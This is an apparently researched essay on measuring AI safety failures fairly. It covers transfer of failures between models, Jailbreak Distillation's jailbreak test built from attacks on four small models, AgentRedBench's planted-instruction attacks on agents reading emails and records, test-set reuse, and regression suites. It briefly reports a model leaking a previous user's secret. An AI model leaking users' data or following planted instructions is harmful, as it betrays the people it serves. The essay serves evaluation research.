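Suppose model A's failures are unrelated to model B's. The table shows what happens if the evaluator gives both models the items each one failed.

| Items | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 baseline items | 10% | 4.5% |
| The 160 follow-up items that B failed | 10% | 40% to 100% |
| The 60 baseline items that A failed | 10% to 100% | 4.5% |

The upper figures apply if a model always responds to an item in the same way, and the lower ones apply if its failures within a cell are due only to chance. In both cases, the model that supplied the items looks worse. B looks at least four times as bad as A on B's items, and A looks at least twice as bad as B on A's items.

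To measure whether B's failures transfer to A, the evaluator needs A's failure rate on the items B failed and its failure rate on items from the same cells that B passed. The second rate is needed because a third model that fails 60% of everything would fail about 60% of the items B failed without sharing any of B's weaknesses. For A, both rates are 10%, so nothing transfers. But in the earlier example of an old and a new version of one model, the new version failed 60% of the items the old one had failed and about 1% of the rest.

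### Datasets built to defeat a model

Language researchers had this problem before chatbots became popular. Models were mastering new benchmarks so quickly that several groups began to build datasets to be hard for a particular model. On Dynabench, a platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues presented in 2021, people wrote questions that a current model got wrong but other people could answer. Other groups filtered large datasets by running a model on them and removing the questions it answered easily.

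Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried one such filter with 18 models. Filtering with a stronger model made the dataset harder, but the choice of filtering model could change how the tested models ranked. In smaller experiments on datasets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately. The filter also kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on the most doubtful answers.

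In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) also object that such a dataset leaves out whatever the chosen model already does well, even if the task requires it, so a different model that fails there does not score any lower. B's 160 items have this fault because they all come from four cells. Most of A's failures are in the other 56 cells and would not be counted.

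### Do questions aimed at one model defeat others?

Brown and colleagues used task elicitation, in which an evaluator agent writes new questions based on a model's past mistakes. They found that questions aimed at strong models generally made weaker ones fail too, though o1-mini was an exception on forecasting questions. This is only weak evidence of shared weaknesses, since a weaker model will also fail questions that are simply hard. The evidence would be stronger if questions written against a weak model also made a strong one fail.

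Faulty questions also transfer well between models, because a wrong answer key marks good models wrong for answering correctly. Brown and colleagues had 20 people check 20 of their generated questions about factual accuracy. The majority agreed with the judge model on every question, but the average agreement between the checkers was only 71%. The questions were probably sound, but some people found them debatable.

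Other failures occur mostly in one model, such as Opus's tendency to reveal a previous user's secret in the contests run by Jain and colleagues. An evaluator therefore can't know in advance whether a failure will transfer to other models.

### Turning attacks on four models into a common test

An evaluator can build a fixed test from prompts that work against more than one model. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) began with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They ran existing attack methods against four small open models (two Llama, one Gemma and one OLMo) to produce a pool of candidate prompts. They then chose 500 prompts, mostly by how many of the four models each one had worked against, and gave the same 500 to models that had not been used to build the test.

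The table shows the results of single-message attacks on ten held-out models. The researchers counted two models as distinguishable if the 95% confidence intervals around their failure rates didn't overlap.

| How they chose the 500 prompts | Average failure rate | Distinguishable pairs, of 45 | Requests covered, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 53.1% | 39 | 190 |
| Those that defeated the most development models | 81.8% | 32 | 155 |
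| The best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 | 200 |
| A combination of both rules | 80.3% | 34 | 200 |

A transfer rate should be compared with the failure rate on prompts chosen at random from the same pool. Compared with random choice, choosing prompts that had made four small models fail raised the failure rate of ten other models by almost 29 percentage points, so many of the failures weren't specific to the four small models.

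The researchers also checked whether the test was biased against the model families used to develop it. When they rebuilt it without the two Llama development models, the failure rate of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. When they rebuilt it without the Gemma development model, Gemma 2 27B's rate fell from 90.2% to 88.6%. All four rates they compared this way fell slightly, which could reflect a small bias, but with 500 prompts the changes are small enough to be chance.

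Transfer had at least one large exception. The paper's text puts every held-out model above 60%, but one of its tables gives 7% for a version of Llama 3 8B. That model may be very safe, or it may have weaknesses that the development models don't share. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, because its selection rule ranks prompts that defeat all four development models above prompts that defeat only one. If no development model shared B's four weak cells, the test would leave out most of the prompts that could expose them.

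The prompts that produced the most failures were also less useful for telling models apart. If most prompts make most models fail, the scores bunch together near the top. But with attacks spread over several messages, the combined rule both produced more failures than random choice (78.1% against 46.0%) and distinguished more pairs of models (36 against 31).

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues don't regard their test as a replacement for red-teaming, and it leaves out over-refusal. But it avoids the worst unfairness of the table comparing A and B, because its items came from neither model.

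### Scenarios filtered on one model

Even a small company can now generate more test scenarios than it can use, and one model's failures are a convenient way to choose among them. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested AI agents that read emails, calendars and customer records containing instructions planted by an attacker. Dingeto and Leeney wrote 1,731 scenarios and kept the 215 on which Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly failed while they were developing the test. Both work for StackOne, which released a filter against such attacks with the paper.

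Eight models were then tested on the 215 scenarios, with up to five attempts per scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 32.1% of them, three versions of GPT-5.4 between 63.7% and 72.6%, Haiku 79.5%, and three Gemini models between 78.6% and 81.4%. Haiku also wrote the attacks and judged the results, although GPT-5.4 agreed with it about whether harm had occurred in 92.1% of a sample of 178 attempts.

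Dingeto and Leeney call these failure rates an upper bound on what a random sample of scenarios would show, and base their argument on how the models rank. The filter should have raised Haiku's rate the most, yet one of the Gemini models failed slightly more often, so the scenarios do not cause failures only in Haiku.

The ranking of the two models could still be a result of the filter, which kept scenarios that Haiku had already failed. Haiku failed about 171 of the 215 remaining scenarios and Sonnet about 69, a difference of 102. If Haiku passed all 1,516 discarded scenarios, Sonnet would need to fail only about 7% of them to match Haiku's failures over the whole pool. That assumption is extreme, because Haiku would probably fail some of them on another try. Dingeto and Leeney attribute the 47-point gap mainly to differences in safety training, but some of it may come from how the scenarios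 were selected.

A fairer filter would use several models and leave those models out of the ranking, as in *Jailbreak Distillation*. If the evaluator also wants to rank the filtering models, a random sample of the discarded scenarios would show how much the filter had changed the order. If Sonnet failed 7% of the discarded scenarios, a sample of 150 would include about ten failures, which would be enough to notice.

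### How repairs use up a test

A developer who repairs a model and then reports its new score on the same test uses that test both to guide the repairs and to measure the result. Each repair guided by the score carries some information about the test items into the model, even if the developer never sees the items.

Suppose the developer sees only B's total score on a hidden test of 600 items. They make B more careful with requests that mention a spouse, and B passes two more items. The developer has learned that this change helps on some of the test's items, so they keep the change and try another. After 50 rounds, B has the changes that raised its score on these 600 items, and some of those changes may not help with other requests.

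Luck can produce a similar result. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and their failures are independent. On average, the best of the 20 will fail about 7.7% of the 600 items, but it will still fail 10% of new items on average.

The possible error is much larger when each version depends on earlier scores. If the developer chooses all k versions before seeing any score on n items, the error grows roughly with √(log k / n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) cites earlier results showing that the worst-case error grows with √(k / n) if the developer adapts to the scores. Going from ten versions to 1,000 multiplies the error by about 1.7 if the versions are chosen in advance, and by ten in the adaptive worst case. These results concern models that predict one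 of two labels, and the worst case requires someone who designs submissions to extract the answers. A developer making honest repairs will usually cause a smaller error. But safety developers often see the failed items in full, which reveals much more than a score does.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy is to limit how much each reported score reveals about the test. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a method that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt developed with Cynthia Dwork and others. The developer has an open practice set, and the evaluator keeps a hidden set of the same kind. When the developer asks for a score, the evaluator compares the results on both sets. If they are close, the developer gets the practice score, which they could have calculated themselves, so they learn almost nothing about the hidden items. If the results differ by more than a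 threshold, the developer gets the score on the hidden set with random noise added.

For example, suppose B's repaired version fails 8% of the practice items and 9% of the hidden ones. The evaluator reports 8%. After another repair, B fails 2% of the practice items but 15% of the hidden ones, so the evaluator reports a noisy figure, such as 14%. The developer learns that the repair has overfit to the practice items, but the noise hides the effect of any single hidden item. Such warnings make the hidden set less reliable as a test, so the evaluator has to limit their number.

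The usual alternative is to require researchers to specify their whole analysis in advance. Google's account of the method describes this as too restrictive for most work, and it would be too restrictive here because developers can't plan a repair until they know what failed.

The Ladder is simpler because it solves a narrower problem. Avrim Blum and Hardt designed it for competitions, where it is often enough to find the best model or keep a ranking (*Climbing a shaky ladder*, 2017). The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, a developer whose model starts with a failure rate of 10% can get at most ten new scores, however many versions they submit.

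The Ladder is well suited to ranking but not to repair, because a developer who hears only that B hasn't improved doesn't know which cell still fails. AgentRedBench has a similar trade-off. Its maintainers keep the scenarios private and return only overall results, which slows the leak of information but means that developers have to find the faults with other tests.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

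Reusing the same test data has damaged ordinary benchmarks less than it could in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Competitors had repeatedly tested themselves against the public ranking, while the final ranking used data that nobody had tested on. The comparison showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

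One explanation is that competing models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that models for the image benchmark ImageNet agreed in their predictions far more than their accuracy would imply, and proves that such similarity reduces overfitting. In the example of 20 equally good versions, if they all fail nearly the same items, their scores hardly differ, so picking the best one gains little.

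*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay by Hardt on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet largely held on other datasets, including one designed to differ from it as much as possible. The models' scores changed, even on similar datasets. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though researchers put the test sets online and competed on them for years. Statisticians would have locked the test sets away.

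Hardt is less confident about today's language models. Their developers train them on huge collections of web text, so nobody outside knows how much a model has been trained on tasks like those in the test. Many benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

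Training can distort a comparison between models even when no developer cheats. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on test data from using knowledge of the task during training, and they don't consider the second malpractice. A developer who trains B on new privacy cases written after a red-team report is using knowledge of the task, and should do so. But B may then beat a model whose developer never saw such a report, partly because B was trained on that kind of question.

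*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same training for the task before testing it. For safety tests, this would measure how safe each model could become with the same preparation, but a buyer wants to know how safe the released version is. Outsiders also often can't retrain a proprietary model.

Keeping items secret may not be enough to keep a test useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. Expert curation affected how well a benchmark held up, but keeping its test data private did not. Saturation can simply mean that models have improved, so this isn't direct evidence about overfitting.

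The reassuring evidence is mostly that model rankings carry over to new data. Failure rates didn't carry over, and a failure rate is what a developer who has repaired B wants to report. A repair is also fitted much more closely to particular items than an ordinary new model is. So ImageNet's long usefulness as a test set does little to justify training B on its 160 failures and then testing it on the same 160.

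### What old failures show about a new version

A regression suite of old failures takes little work to run because the items are already written, and any failure shows the developer exactly where to look. But passing the suite proves little. The table compares two repairs of B, assuming that B always responds to an item the same way.

| Version of B | Old failures that still fail, of 160 | Fresh items from the four weak cells that fail, of 100 |
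|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 160 | 40 |
| Patched to pass the known items | 0 | 40 |
| Repaired so that the cells fail 5% of the time | 20 | 5 |

The patch gets a perfect score on the regression suite but leaves the weakness untouched. The real repair scores lower on the suite even though it removes seven-eighths of the failures, so a developer who judged by the suite alone would release the patch. Testing both versions on 100 fresh items would almost certainly reveal the difference between 40 failures and 5.

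Regression to the mean can also make the suite show an improvement that never happened. If B had a 40% chance of failing each of the 160 items on every run, it would fail only about 64 on a second run without any repair. The same effect appeared in AgentRedBench. Haiku had failed at least partly in all 215 scenarios during development, but it failed 79.5% of them when the researchers ran the unchanged model again with newly written attacks. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one shows how much of a drop comes from this effect.

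A suite of old failures also can't detect new ones. In the earlier example of two versions, the new version failed six items that the old one had passed, and the suite would have contained none of them. Safety fixes are especially likely to cause new failures, because the easiest way to stop a privacy leak is to make the model refuse more often. Adding a sample of items the old version passed, including harmless requests from related cells, would catch some of these failures.

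The fresh items have to come from the same cell, because items from an easier one would make any repair look good. They also can't be near-copies of the old items, because a patched model would pass those. The safest method is to set items aside before the repair begins. The evaluator could split the 400 follow-up items at random, give half to the developer with their results, and seal the rest. Both halves then come from the same source, and the developer can't have trained on the sealed half.

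Sealing half the items leaves the developer with about 80 failures instead of 160. Huang and colleagues found that repairs kept improving up to about 150 to 200 training examples, so 80 may be too few for the best repair. The sealed items also become less useful as the developer learns their results, so an evaluator who expects five rounds of repair could divide them into five batches of 40 and open one per round. Forty items are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 40% from one of 5%, since the expected counts are 16 and 2, but not to distinguish 10% from 5%.

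Replacing the test items doesn't necessarily ruin comparisons over time. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues rebuilt their test without any of the original prompts, 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models kept the same order. An evaluator can make the comparison more reliable by testing both the old and new versions of B on the new items, so that an unusually easy batch helps both.

### When a failure should belong to one model

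A team repairing B wants items that fit B. If B leaks addresses whenever it has a customer database, its developer doesn't care whether A does the same. Keeping only the failures that transfer to other models would even be harmful, because it would remove faults that a common test is unlikely to find. B's 160 items are unfair to B, but for repair that doesn't matter until someone publishes B's failure rate beside A's.

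But a failure can be specific to B and still be general in the way a developer needs. In each of its weak cells, B fails two-fifths of all items, including ones nobody has written yet, so repairing one failure there can prevent many others. The same is not true of a single odd sentence that B fails once but handles correctly after any small change. Because both kinds of failure are specific to B, testing A would not distinguish them, but testing B on new items from the same cell would.

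The repair team can still use other models to check the items. If A and several unrelated models all fail an item that B failed, the models may share a weakness, perhaps from similar training data. The answer key may also be wrong, or the judge may be too strict. Someone should read the item and the responses before the developer trains B to behave differently.
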